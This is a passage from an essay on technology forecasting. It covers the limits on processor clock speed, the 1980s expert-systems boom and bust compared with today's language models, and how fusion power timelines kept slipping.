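| 2016 | 28.8 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The recalculated speeds come surprisingly close. Some of that is luck, since the calculation leaves out leakage and several other changes in chip design, but the match suggests that the roadmap's error was mostly in the voltage. The problem was also visible in the tables, which have the threshold voltage falling from 0.19 to 0.05 volts between 2001 and 2007 and the current that leaks through a switched-off transistor rising a hundredfold.

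Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's design group, listed the tension between "requirement" and "prediction" among its difficulties. The figures were partly targets for suppliers, which may explain why they stayed in the table next to the evidence against them. An earlier scenario in the same slides assumed no further innovation in chip design, with clock speed doubling every four years until 2005 and every six years after that. It gave 3.4 GHz for 2005, a little below Intel's 3.8, but it implied 4.8 GHz for 2008, which Intel's desktop chips had still not reached in 2016.

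Clock speeds have risen slowly since the mid-2000s. IBM reached 5.2 GHz in a heavily cooled mainframe in 2010, and Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2024 could reach 6.2 GHz for short periods. Desktop speeds rose about 1.6-fold from 2004 to 2024, compared with 50-fold in the 1990s.

### More processors instead of faster ones

Gelsinger had also described a solution, which was to put more than one processor, or core, on a chip. He cited a rule of thumb from his colleague Fred Pollack that doubling a processor's area in a new design gives only about 1.4 times the performance. Two simple cores take up the same area as the larger processor and can do up to twice the work of one. They can also use power more efficiently. Two cores running at 80% of full speed and 80% of full voltage use 2 × 0.8³, or 1.02 times, the power of one core at full speed and voltage, and together do up to 1.6 times the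 work.

That works only if there is something for both cores to do. Gelsinger thought the approach suited servers, which handle many separate transactions at once. For a single program, the gain depends on the share of the work, *p*, that programmers can divide among *n* cores, a relation known as Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

If 90% of a program can be split among cores, 16 cores make it 6.4 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than 10 times as fast. If only half can be split, the limit is twice as fast. Graphics processors have hundreds or thousands of small cores. A thousand cores make a program about 500 times as fast if 99.9% of it can be split, but less than 10 times as fast if 90% can.

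Drawing images and training neural networks kept getting much faster because they consist largely of multiplications that a chip can do at the same time. Programs in which each step needs the result of the previous one sped up far less. This is one reason computing power per dollar grew much more on graphics chips than on ordinary processors after 2005.

### Limits on a goal and limits on a method

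Hubbert's ceiling and the clock-speed ceiling each limited one method of reaching a goal. Hubbert's total limited how much oil the drilling of the 1950s could extract. Leakage limited how much sooner computers could finish calculations by switching transistors faster. But for programs that nobody could split into parts to run in parallel, a faster clock was nearly the only way to finish sooner, so the limit on clock speed was nearly a limit on the goal.

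Some limits apply to the goal itself, such as the amount of oil in the rock or the least energy that physics allows for a calculation. A new method can't get past such a limit, so a forecast based on one is much safer. But people usually state limits on a method as if they were limits on the goal. "The United States has 150 billion barrels of oil" sounds like a statement about geology, but the figure depends on the methods used to extract the oil. Forecasts that AI developers would run out of training data similarly present a limit on one way of improving AI as a limit on AI progress.

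A forecaster in 1956 could have seen from Hubbert's paper that its total for oil was defined by the methods in use, and that two-thirds of the oil lay outside that total. A few years earlier, Weeks had put the Middle East's total at 155 billion barrels. By 1956 proved reserves alone had passed that figure, so Hubbert raised it to 375 billion. Because the estimate had more than doubled in less than a decade, it was unlikely to reflect a physical constant. The ceiling on clock speed depended on the thermal energy of electrons at room temperature, which no new design or material was going to change. Forecasters therefore had reason to expect that ceiling to hold, and equal reason to look at what buyers wanted from a faster clock and whether they could get it another way.

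Telling the two kinds of limit apart does not show when a new technology will get past a limit. In 2001 IBM was already shipping a processor with two cores, and video games had created a market for graphics chips, so a forecaster could have expected the switch away from faster clocks within a few years. Hydraulic fracturing was also in commercial use by 1956, in ordinary wells, and Hubbert knew it well enough to publish a standard paper on its mechanics the next year. But companies could not use it to produce shale oil on a large scale until half a century later, after horizontal drilling had improved and oil prices had risen. Nobody in 1956 had grounds to predict when that would happen, and a forecaster who had correctly called Hubbert's total a limit on a method would still have seen 38 years of falling output.

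## Expert systems

In the early 1980s, people forecast a boom in artificial intelligence by extrapolating from the early success of expert systems, which relied on hand-written rules. Companies built thousands of these systems, but the rules became harder to maintain as the systems grew, and no better method was ready when buyers lost interest around 1990. The forecasters waited about three decades for the boom, and Hubbert's critics waited half a century for a technology that could reach the oil he had left out.

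### Rules, chains and interviews

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts and rules about one narrow subject, and the inference engine is a general program that applies them to a case. Here is a tiny invented knowledge base for repairing heating boilers:

- Rule 1: IF the boiler is cold AND the gas valve is open, THEN the burner is not staying lit.
- Rule 2: IF the burner is not staying lit AND the igniter sparks, THEN the flame sensor is dirty.
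- Rule 3: IF the flame sensor is dirty, THEN clean it before ordering parts.

The engine can work through these rules in either direction. Forward chaining starts from the facts. Suppose a repairer types in that the boiler is cold, the valve is open and the igniter sparks. These facts satisfy rule 1, which adds the fact that the burner is not staying lit. Rule 2 now applies, then rule 3, and the program prints its advice. Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion, such as a dirty flame sensor, and looks for a rule that leads to it. Rule 2 does, and one of its conditions depends on rule 1, so the program asks the repairer about the boiler and the valve.

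Many systems also attached a number to each rule to show how much the specialist trusted it. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on infections, calculated the certainty of a conclusion by multiplying the rule's number by the certainty of its weakest condition. If rule 1 has the number 0.9 and rule 2 has 0.7, and the repairer is sure of the observations, the certainty that the sensor is dirty is 0.63. The program can also list the rules it used, so the repairer can check them.

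A "knowledge engineer" interviews specialists about how they decide, writes their answers as rules, tests the rules on old cases and goes back to the specialists when a result is wrong. The Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems*, the text of an exhibit from 1985–86, describes the rules as very explicit statements of the reasoning that human experts go through.

Because the engine was separate from the rules about a subject, a company could sell it without rules, as an "expert system shell", and let customers add their own. Builders could also improve a system by adding rules without rewriting the program. The AI researcher Ted Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, recalls the slogan of the period, "in the knowledge lies the power". Forecasters assumed that this paradigm of adding knowledge would keep working as the systems got bigger.

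### XCON

Much of the optimism rested on one program, R1. Customers of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large American computer maker, chose the parts for their machines from thousands, many of which worked only in certain combinations. A typical VAX-11 computer had about 90 components, according to *The Formative Years*, by John McDermott, whose group developed R1. Technical editors checked each order by hand, which delayed sales. DEC had tried and failed three times to automate the work with ordinary programs. In 1978 it turned to McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon University, and R1, a rule-based program, went into regular use in January 1980. DEC later called it XCON.

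Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, explain why the fourth attempt, XCON, worked when the others had not. An ordinary program mixed the knowledge about parts into its code, so engineers could not easily see how one piece of that knowledge affected another or add to it later. In XCON, a single rule might cover just one step, such as checking for panel space after choosing a module to install.

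XCON's knowledge base grew from about 750 rules in 1980 to 2,500 by early 1985, 3,500 in 1986 and 6,200 in 1987. By 1986 XCON was configuring more than 97% of VAX-11 orders. Customers paid only once their machines worked, so DEC was paid sooner when fewer parts were missing. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, from around 1988, puts the savings at $25 million a year, and a course text from the University of Auckland cites DEC's claim of about $40 million.

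Both figures probably make the technology look better than it was. INPUT's *Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985), a market research report for corporate computing managers, doubted that anyone had worked out what XCON cost to develop. It also noted that IBM checked orders for a more complex product line, in larger volumes, without an expert system. DEC's three failures suggest that the task was hard to program conventionally, at least for DEC. But XCON's savings came from automating the task, and only part of them depended on using rules.

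DEC also nearly canceled the project three times. Bobrow and colleagues blame the word "expert", which led people at the company to expect a finished specialist from a prototype that still made mistakes.

### Forecasts of the boom

Investors and market researchers saw XCON as the start of a trend. Senator puts commercial investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985. The best-known forecast was a $4 billion market, but the actual market was smaller "by an order of magnitude", according to Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*. In 1985 some market researchers forecast that sales of Lisp machines, computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used, would reach $1 billion by 1990. INPUT repeated that figure with heavy sarcasm, yet its own market forecast that year, *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985), had a section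 headed "AI Market Exploding".

Around 1988, IBM had 50 expert systems in use and expected the number to double each year for the next few years. Du Pont had 200 and expected 2,000 by 1990, which meant more than tripling the number each year. Time magazine estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 systems were in daily use across the country and that the number was growing by 50% a year.

Extending that growth for two years gives between 2,250 and 6,750 systems in 1990. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now* (1990), an issue of a trade newsletter, counted several hundred mid-sized to large systems and several thousand smaller ones early that year. The short-term trend in the number of systems therefore roughly held, but it was a poor guide to revenue because most of the systems were small. The best-selling tool for building them cost $249 and often sold for less.

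Expert systems were also hard to count. INPUT called a transportation company that a business magazine had listed as a user of expert systems. The company's head of information systems assumed the magazine meant a dispatching program, which used linear programming, a standard mathematical method without expert rules.

The newsletter printed its earlier sales forecasts beside its estimates of actual sales, which few forecasters of the time did. The table covers American sales of the more expensive tools for building expert systems.

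| Type of tool | Sold in 1988 | Forecast for 1989 | Sold in 1989 | Revenue in 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized (mostly $5,000 to $8,000) | 3,500 | 7,000 | 4,500 | about $30 million |
| Mainframe | 175 | 400 | 237 | about $22 million |

Sales of mid-sized tools were 2,500 below the forecast. The editors had counted some European sales as American and so believed that 1988 sales were 4,500. Their forecast therefore assumed growth of 56%. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about 5,400, so the wrong starting point explains more than half of the miss. Slower growth explains the rest. After seeing these results, the editors called 1990 a good year and expected even better ones in 1991 and 1992.

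*If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) reports that the Japanese government's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1981, aimed to make AI a reality by 1992. Its engineers planned parallel computers that could perform between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second. Their largest machines reached roughly the low end of that range, but the intelligent applications did not follow. Phillips cites explanations from later books, including inflated expectations, the difficulty of setting up a new kind of research institute in Japan, and researchers' lack of enthusiasm.

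Fear of Japan led other governments to spend more on AI. Britain started its Alvey program in 1983, and the US defense research agency, DARPA, started Strategic Computing the same year, with a budget of about $500 million over five years. DARPA's plan tied AI research to three military goals: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. DARPA estimated that the vehicle would need about 6,500 rules, running at about 7,000 rules a second, when existing systems averaged about 2,000 rules and ran 50 to 100 a second. XCON had almost that many rules by 1987, but DARPA gave up on the vehicle at the end of the decade. The program had some success, as a system that used AI planning methods helped the US military move troops and supplies in the Gulf War.

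Douglas Lenat was the most patient forecaster. In 1984 he began Cyc at MCC, a research consortium of American computer companies, to write down common sense, the everyday knowledge that specialists never think to mention. He expected that after about ten years of entering knowledge by hand, Cyc would know enough to learn the rest largely by reading. When Lenat died in 2023, Cyc had not reached that point, and his company was still adding to it.

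### What the extra rules cost

All these forecasts assumed that builders could keep adding knowledge with a reasonable amount of work. Bobrow and colleagues report that DEC spent more than 50 person-years as XCON grew from about 700 rules to 3,500. That is roughly one additional rule per person per week, and the total excludes much of the time specialists spent answering the builders' questions. About half of the added rules corrected or refined what XCON already did, and the rest extended it to new machines and new tasks such as laying out cables.

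The rules also went out of date as DEC changed its products. By 1987 about half of XCON's 6,200 rules, or roughly 3,100, changed every year. If changing a rule took as long as adding one had, this work would have occupied nearly 60 people. The true number was probably lower, because the earlier effort had included upkeep too, but a company with many such systems would still have needed a lot of skilled staff just to keep them up to date.

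Upkeep per rule tends to rise as a system grows, because any new rule can interact with any of the old ones. A set of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. When XCON grew about eightfold, from 750 rules to 6,200, the number of pairs grew 68-fold, from about 281,000 to 19.2 million. The rules in most pairs never affect each other, but an engineer cannot be sure which ones do.

A former participant in XCON's transfer to DEC described the difficulty of adding rules in a comment on Software Memories' *AI memories*. After McDermott interviewed an expert and added the new rules, the program would run in an endless loop, and finding the cause took hours. To control the looping, the programmers added a kind of clock that forced rules to run in a set order, although the method was supposed to let the engine choose the right rule by itself. DEC eventually designed a new rule language, RIME, to make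 XCON easier to change.

The other weakness was that the systems gave no warning when a case fell outside their rules. Suppose the boiler in the invented example is cold because its gas tank is empty. The valve is open and the igniter sparks, so the program advises cleaning the flame sensor, with the same certainty of 0.63 as before. No rule mentions the tank, and the program cannot detect that a rule is missing. Researchers called this brittleness. INPUT called it "fragility" and warned managers that the systems "may not work, and you may not know it."

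Adding rules could fix any particular gap, but someone had to find the gap first. Narrow systems also could not easily share knowledge. XSEL, DEC's program for helping salespeople, overlapped heavily with XCON, yet DEC needed a separate group of engineers for each.

At a 2018 meeting of the field's pioneers, Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford recalled interviewing the head of Fujitsu's laboratories, a strong supporter of AI, in about 1987 (Computer History Museum, *AI*, 2018). Feigenbaum asked him what message to take back to America, and he answered, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge."

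A small demonstration revealed none of this. Teknowledge, one of the leading companies, showed customers a wine adviser with about 40 rules, a number any tool could handle. When the analyst who runs Software Memories suggested a more serious example, the company said it lacked the resources. He later wished he had paid more attention to that answer.

### Doubters at the time

Several well-placed people saw the problem early. At the main American AI conference in 1984, Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, called it "shockingly deficient in developing theories of machine learning." IBM's chief scientist, Lewis Branscomb, worried about excessive claims and said the conference had only 70 papers, while he would have expected 700 to 1,400 at a materials science meeting of that size. Terry Winograd, another AI pioneer, told Time that the "patchwork rationality" of expert systems could hide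 the unforeseen consequences of decisions, especially military ones.

INPUT based its predictions on a remark it attributed to Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century writer on computing, that people first overrate a new technology and then undervalue it. It thought people were still overrating expert systems and would continue to do so until some large systems failed. It predicted that sales of Lisp machines and shells would spread beyond universities for a while, but that companies selling general-purpose systems would struggle, upkeep would take too much time and money, and everyone involved would eventually undervalue the technology. It also expected that AI would not have to retreat to the universities for 20 or 30 years for lack of funding.

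Most of these criticisms were right, and they were far more accurate than the market forecasts. But INPUT gave no dates, and its claim that other methods could solve more than 95% of the problems better was an impression, not a survey result. Minsky identified learning as what was missing but did not forecast when it would arrive. Even a reader who accepted every criticism in 1985 would not have known when to expect the replacement.

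### Lisp machines and what replaced the rules

General-purpose workstations replaced Lisp machines in the late 1980s, which changed the hardware that expert systems ran on but not how they worked. Learning from data replaced hand-written rules as the main method of AI much later. Histories of the period often treat these two replacements as one.

In 1985 a Symbolics 3600, the best-known Lisp machine, cost between $59,000 and $84,000, according to INPUT. Its makers had designed the hardware around Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary computers. But companies such as Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations, which improved faster, to many more customers. On Nordhaus's figures, the cost of computing halved every 0.9 years between 1985 and 1995. At that pace, if a Lisp machine ran Lisp five times as fast as an ordinary machine for the same money, ordinary machines would have caught up in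 about two years unless its makers kept improving it too.

XCON's original Lisp version was too slow for daily use, so DEC had already rewritten its engine in a conventional language, which removed the need for Lisp hardware. In 1986, Bobrow and colleagues thought the new low-cost Lisp machines might have made the rewrite unnecessary. But the industry followed DEC. By early 1990, the Cutter newsletter expected the use of Lisp workstations to decline steadily, and companies were choosing tools that ran on IBM mainframes and personal computers. The forecast of a $1 billion market in Lisp machines failed much as a forecast for vacuum tubes would have, because another device took over the work.

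For expert systems themselves, cheaper hardware was good news. It lowered the price of running rules, but the price of obtaining them hardly changed.

No comparable technology was ready to replace the rules. Senator describes a second "AI winter", a period of low funding and interest, from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. Researchers tried case-based reasoning, which looks up similar past cases instead of applying rules, but many applications did little more than retrieve the cases. Statistical learning was starting to move out of the laboratory, and in the 2000s companies used it for tasks such as detecting fraud and recommending products. Research on neural networks had revived in the mid-1980s, but there was too little data and computing power for them to take over most of the work. They did so after 2012, once researchers could train them on graphics chips.

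Driverless vehicles show how far results could lag behind plans. DARPA's 1983 plan covered about ten years. In 2004 the agency offered a prize for a driverless race across the Mojave Desert, and no vehicle finished. Five finished in 2005, 22 years after the plan, and the winner, from Stanford, used machine learning to recognize drivable ground. These vehicles were still far from able to cope with a battlefield or a city.

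Rule-based software remained in use in the meantime. Software companies built rule processing into database systems, and banks and airlines kept using rules to approve credit and schedule maintenance. A forecast of the number of computer programs containing if-then rules might have been quite accurate. The forecasts that failed were about a separate industry selling expertise and how soon computers would match specialists across most kinds of work.

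### What happened to the first systems

The best evidence on why companies stopped using expert systems is Gill's follow-up of the first commercial wave. Gill started from a 1987 catalog of commercial applications and collected details on an important subset of them by telephone. Between 1987 and 1992, companies abandoned or stopped using most of the systems, while about a third continued to thrive.

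If a third of expert systems survived five years, about 80% survived each year. For the total to grow by 50% a year, as Time reported around 1988, companies would have had to build new systems equal to 70% of the existing stock every year, with 50% for growth and 20% to replace losses. A forecaster who counted only new systems would have missed the losses.

Gill found that the most significant causes of many systems' short lives appeared to be managerial. Users did not accept the system, the developers left, the company could not move from building the system to maintaining it, or the company's priorities changed. Poor technical performance and failure to save money were not the causes. Phillips, who interviewed people from the AI companies of the 1980s, also put much of the blame on management. The founders were inexperienced academics who could not decide whether they were selling products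 or consulting, and their software often did not work with customers' existing computers. At the 2018 meeting, Brad Allen of Inference Corporation, a maker of expert system tools, recalled sales of a million dollars a month soon after its launch and called them an illusion, because all the buyers were early adopters.

This counts against the idea that brittle technology alone killed expert systems, but two of Gill's causes are partly technical. Losing a developer is much more serious when few other people can safely change the rules. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes this problem, which arose when other people took over the day-to-day running of the program from its original developer. If upkeep grew faster than the knowledge base, one would also expect trouble in moving to maintenance.

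Gill's sample also leaves out systems that never got far enough to enter a catalog, so it probably understates technical failure. A five-year survival rate of a third means less without a comparison, since companies abandon plenty of ordinary software within five years. Senator notes that AI projects failed for the same non-technical reasons as other software projects. Senator adds that the problem an expert system solved was often a small part of the job, a reason that is neither purely technical nor managerial. Diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's day, so even a perfect diagnostic program would not have saved much time.

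### The comparison with language models

Senator uses this history to describe three ways the present boom in large language models might end. The first is disillusionment, in which the technology fails to meet inflated expectations and loses its funding, as he thinks happened with expert systems. The second is realism, in which the boom subsides slowly and the technology becomes one tool among many. The third is explosion, in which the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did. He hopes for realism and thinks it most likely, but gives no probabilities or dates.

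The two booms are alike in some respects. Both began with impressive research results and attracted money before most companies knew how to use the technology. Senator cites a finding by a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The causes Gill found, such as users who don't accept a system and owners who change their priorities, could affect any new software, however capable. But a failed pilot is weaker evidence than Gill's cases, because his systems were already in commercial use when their owners dropped them.

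AI research and investment are much larger now than in the 1980s. At the first conference of the American AI association, in 1980, eight papers had "expert" or "expert system" in the title. Papers with "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title rose from one in 2022 to 264 in 2025. Corporate investment in AI passed $252 billion in 2024, more than 80 times the $1 billion of 1985 after inflation, although the 2024 figure covers all kinds of AI. The extra money pays for many more attempts to find a successor if the present method stalls, but it does not make a forecast correct.

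The hardware is also only partly comparable. Language models need special chips, as expert systems once seemed to, but Lisp machines came from small companies that sold mainly to research laboratories. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, is one of the most valuable companies in the world, and its chips fit into the same data centers as other computers. A cheaper general-purpose machine is therefore much less likely to overtake them the way Sun's workstations overtook the Lisp machine.

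The most important difference between expert systems and language models is how they acquire knowledge. A company that bought an expert-system shell in 1985 got a program with no knowledge in it, and adding that knowledge was the main expense. A language model comes with knowledge that it learned from enormous quantities of text, which took computing power instead of interviews with experts. The drawback, Senator points out, is that nobody has checked all this knowledge and people can hardly inspect it, whereas an engineer could at least read XCON's rules. But the bottleneck that Fujitsu's research chief complained of in 1987 no longer limits how much a model can learn about ordinary subjects.

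Senator wrote soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. He says the release made people more skeptical that scaling alone would lead to general intelligence, but OpenAI has released much stronger models since. Buyers of expert systems saw no such improvement, and many of the tools on sale in 1989 still used the same kind of if-then rules as MYCIN did in the 1970s.

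## Fusion power timelines

Unlike progress in vacuum tubes and processor clock speed, progress in fusion power stalled before any successor took over. Physicists raised their main measure of progress about 40,000-fold between 1969 and 1995, but nobody using the same approach beat the 1995 record over the next thirty years. Forecasters kept naming dates for the first power plant. In 1976, US officials published a set of dates with the budgets needed to meet them.

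### What a fusion reactor has to achieve

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as in the sun and the hydrogen bomb. The easiest fuel to burn is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which fuse into a helium nucleus and a neutron. The helium nucleus carries about 20% of the energy and can stay in the fuel and heat it. The neutron escapes with the rest, which a power plant would collect as heat. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must be heated to 100 million degrees Celsius or more. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons.

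A tokamak, the most successful type of machine, holds the plasma in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. Laser fusion crushes a tiny fuel capsule so quickly that some of the fuel burns before it flies apart. Physicists measure the success of both methods by the energy gain, *Q*, the fusion energy released divided by the energy used to heat the fuel. In a tokamak, ignition means that the helium nuclei keep the plasma hot without outside heating.

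The British engineer John Lawson worked out in 1955 what this requires, and Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, explain his reasoning. Suppose a plasma has *n* nuclei per cubic meter at a temperature *T*, and would lose its heat in a time *τ* if the heating stopped. Its heat content is 3*nT*, so it loses 3*nT*/*τ* each second. The helium nuclei supply *n*²⟨σv⟩*ε*/4, where ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature and *ε* is the energy of one helium nucleus. Setting the two equal and multiplying by *T* gives the condition for ignition:

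*n* × *T* × *τ* = 12*T*² / (⟨σv⟩ × *ε*)

The left side is the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time. Physicists measure *T* in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees. At 15 keV the right side is about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³, close to its minimum. By the same reasoning, a gain of 1 needs a sixth of that value, and a gain of 10 needs two-thirds. A real plasma is cooler and thinner near its edge and contains impurities that radiate heat, so the triple product at the center has to be considerably higher than these ideal figures.

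### Forty thousand times better, then a pause

The table gives some of the records for tokamaks, from Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*.

| Year | Machine | Temperature (keV) | Triple product (keV·s/m³) | Share of ideal ignition value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3 (Soviet Union) | 0.3 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 0.0007% |
| 1976 | PLT (US) | 1.5 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.1% |
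| 1978 | Alcator A (US) | 0.8 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.8% |
| 1984 | Alcator C (US) | 1.5 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 4% |
| 1991 | JET (Europe) | 18.6 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 20% |
| 1995 | TFTR (US) | 43 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 26% |

From 1969 to 1984 the record doubled about every 14 months, faster than the number of transistors on a chip. A forecaster in 1984 who extended that trend would have expected the ignition value by about 1990. The forecast would have followed Vanston and Vanston's rule of extending a trend for no more than half its length, since it extended a fifteen-year trend by less than six years. But between 1984 and 1995 the doubling time lengthened to four years, and then the record stopped rising.

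The last entry also makes TFTR look closer to ignition than it was. Density and confinement time can make up for each other, but temperature cannot make up for either. At TFTR's 43 keV, well above the best temperature, ignition would need a triple product of about 8 × 10²¹, ten times what TFTR achieved.

Tokamaks improved in other ways after 1995. JET released 59 megajoules of fusion energy in one experiment in 2021 and 69 megajoules in another in 2023, both records, with gains of 0.33 and 0.37. Its physicists were testing long pulses for the next machine, not trying to raise the triple product. The highest gain in any tokamak is still about two-thirds, which JET reached in 1997.

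Almost every record came from a new machine with a larger plasma, a stronger magnetic field or more heating. TFTR, JET and Japan's JT-60 all started up between 1982 and 1985, and nobody completed a larger tokamak for nearly forty years afterwards. The trend therefore resembles Wright's law more than Moore's, because progress depended on building new machines. It appeared to depend on time only while governments were building them at a steady pace.

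### Dates from 1955 to the present

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. According to TIME's *The Atomic Future* (1955), he predicted that by 1975 people would have controlled fusion, the hydrogen bomb's reaction, and used it to generate useful electric power, and he insisted that this estimate was conservative. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, called fusion a long-range project and expected uranium to remain the standard fuel for some time, barring an unforeseen breakthrough.

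Strauss was right, since in 1975 the best tokamak had reached less than a thousandth of the ignition value. Scientific American reported a weaker version of Bhabha's forecast, that it would be possible to derive energy from controlled fusion within 20 years. By that standard Bhabha was about sixteen years too early, since JET first released more than a megawatt of fusion power in 1991. Modern Power Systems reports that when someone asked him at the next conference how much longer the work would take, he kept to his date and answered "Twenty minus two".

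The most careful forecast was in *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), published by ERDA, the agency that ran US energy research in the mid-1970s. The plan sets out five "Logics", or levels of effort, because the need for fusion, the nation's intent and the funding were all "finally decided by others". Each Logic has its own date for a demonstration reactor, the last step before commercial plants.

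| Logic | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978 (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| I: research at an arbitrary level | might never be built | – |
| II: moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III: aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV: accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V: maximum effective effort | about 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Up to a point, a faster program cost less in total because it had fewer years of salaries and running costs. ERDA also estimated how physics results could change the schedule. Under Logic III, good results could bring the tokamak reactor forward from 1998 to 1995, and poor ones could delay it to 2005. ERDA estimated that a shortage of money, however, could prevent the reactor from being built at all.

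GAO (1979), Congress's auditing office, warned that fusion would not solve the nation's near-term or mid-term energy problems. U.S. Department of Energy (1985) recalled that the plans of 1973 to 1976 had aimed for a working reactor by 2000 and said there was now less urgency. In its budget request for 1996, the department projected a demonstration plant in about 2025 and a commercial one in about 2040, and warned that tight budgets might delay both.

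*How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) collects 45 published remarks from 1986 to 2022, including more recent official dates. A 2012 European roadmap aimed for fusion electricity by 2050, and the US National Academies published a plan in 2021 for a pilot plant by 2040.

| Year of forecast | Source of the date | Target | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Bhabha | 1975 | 20 |
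| 1976 | ERDA, Logic III | 1998 | 22 |
| 1995 | U.S. Department of Energy | 2025 | 30 |
| 2012 | European roadmap | 2050 | 38 |
| 2021 | US National Academies | 2040 | 19 |

### Is fusion always 30 years away?

According to an old joke, fusion is 30 years away and always will be. At times, official target dates have receded even faster than the joke implies. The target moved from 1998 in a 1976 American plan to 2050 in a 2012 European one, a delay of 52 years in 36. The American target alone moved from 1998 to 2025 between 1976 and 1995, a delay of 27 years in 19.

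Takeda and colleagues declare the joke "proven wrong, technically speaking". On their figures fusion was 19.3 years away around 1992, 28.3 years away a decade later, 27.8 around 2012 and 17.8 by 2022. They also fitted straight lines to the remarks. If the joke were exactly true the line would be flat, and if forecasters had stuck to a fixed date it would fall by one year every year. The line for a demonstration plant falls by 0.25 years a year, and the line for a commercial plant by 0.43. (The text of the article swaps these two figures, but its table has them the right way round.)

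Neither slope is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the straight lines can't rule out the joke that fusion always stays the same number of years away. Curved lines fit significantly better and show forecasts growing more pessimistic until the early 2000s and more optimistic afterwards. But at least a dozen of the 45 remarks only repeat the joke, including "Fusion has been 50 years away since I was a boy". Takeda and colleagues count these as forecasts, reasoning that a writer who quotes a number probably believes it, which is doubtful when the writer is complaining about the number.

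A plasma physicist with 60 years in the field suggests a different rule in Physics Today's *Fusion power's future*, that the predicted wait for a reactor always equals the age of the research program, so it grows by a year every year. This rule fits the long slide in the official dates fairly well, but not the recent improvement. The physicist also notes that people used to make the 30-year joke about electric rocket engines, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

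### Physics, size or money

The physics turned out harder than the planners of 1976 hoped. Tokamaks then had ion temperatures of 0.5 to 1.5 keV, and a reactor needed about 10 keV. ERDA knew that nobody could predict how well a much hotter plasma would hold its heat, and scheduled larger machines to find out. In the early 1980s physicists found that heating a tokamak harder made it lose heat faster. In 1982 a German group discovered an operating mode that reduced some of that loss, but reactor designs still had to get larger.

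Even so, the triple product kept rising through the 1980s, and ERDA's forecasts for its next machines were good. It expected TFTR to start in mid-1981, and TFTR started in December 1982. The plan failed at the next step. Logic III called for an ignition test reactor in 1985 and an experimental power plant in 1991, but the United States built none of the several successors to TFTR that it designed.

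Size explains part of this. Heat takes longer to leak out of a larger plasma, so the surest way to raise the triple product was to build a bigger tokamak, and each step cost several times as much as the last. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, will have a steel vacuum vessel 19.4 meters across that weighs about 5,200 tonnes. Its goal is 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10. According to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), it may also need 300 megawatts of electricity to run. Converting 40% of its fusion heat into electricity would produce only 200 megawatts, so even at a gain of 10, a machine like this would use more electricity than it produced.

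Funding shortfalls explain more of the delay. US spending on magnetic fusion peaked in the mid-1980s at roughly $470 million a year, or about $300 million in 1978 dollars. Logic II, the slowest schedule that led to a reactor, needed $413 million in 1984. For 1996, Congress gave fusion 40% less than the Department of Energy had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*. That left about $240 million, or a little over $100 million in 1978 dollars, when Logic II called for $571 million. The gap was far larger for Logic V, the fastest schedule. The department had also finished a large mirror machine, a rival to the tokamak, in 1986 and then shut it down without running any experiments.

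The 1976 dates are therefore hard to call wrong. ERDA had forecast what would happen if Congress paid for the program, and Congress didn't. Only the first Logic, under which a practical reactor "might never be built", resembles what happened. The plan was never properly tested, so nobody knows whether $15 billion would have bought a reactor by 1998. Predicting an actual date in 1976 also required a forecast of how long Congress would stay worried about energy. The energy crisis and the urgency it had created faded in the 1980s as oil became cheap again.

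Lack of money can't fully explain fusion's delays. The United States did only about a third of the world's fusion research in 1976, and Europe and Japan, which kept up their programs better, reached the same plateau. ITER has had far more money than any earlier fusion machine and is still far behind schedule. Its original schedule, reported in World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project*, put first plasma in 2018 and deuterium-tritium operation in 2026. The latest baseline, from 2024, puts deuterium-tritium operation in 2039.

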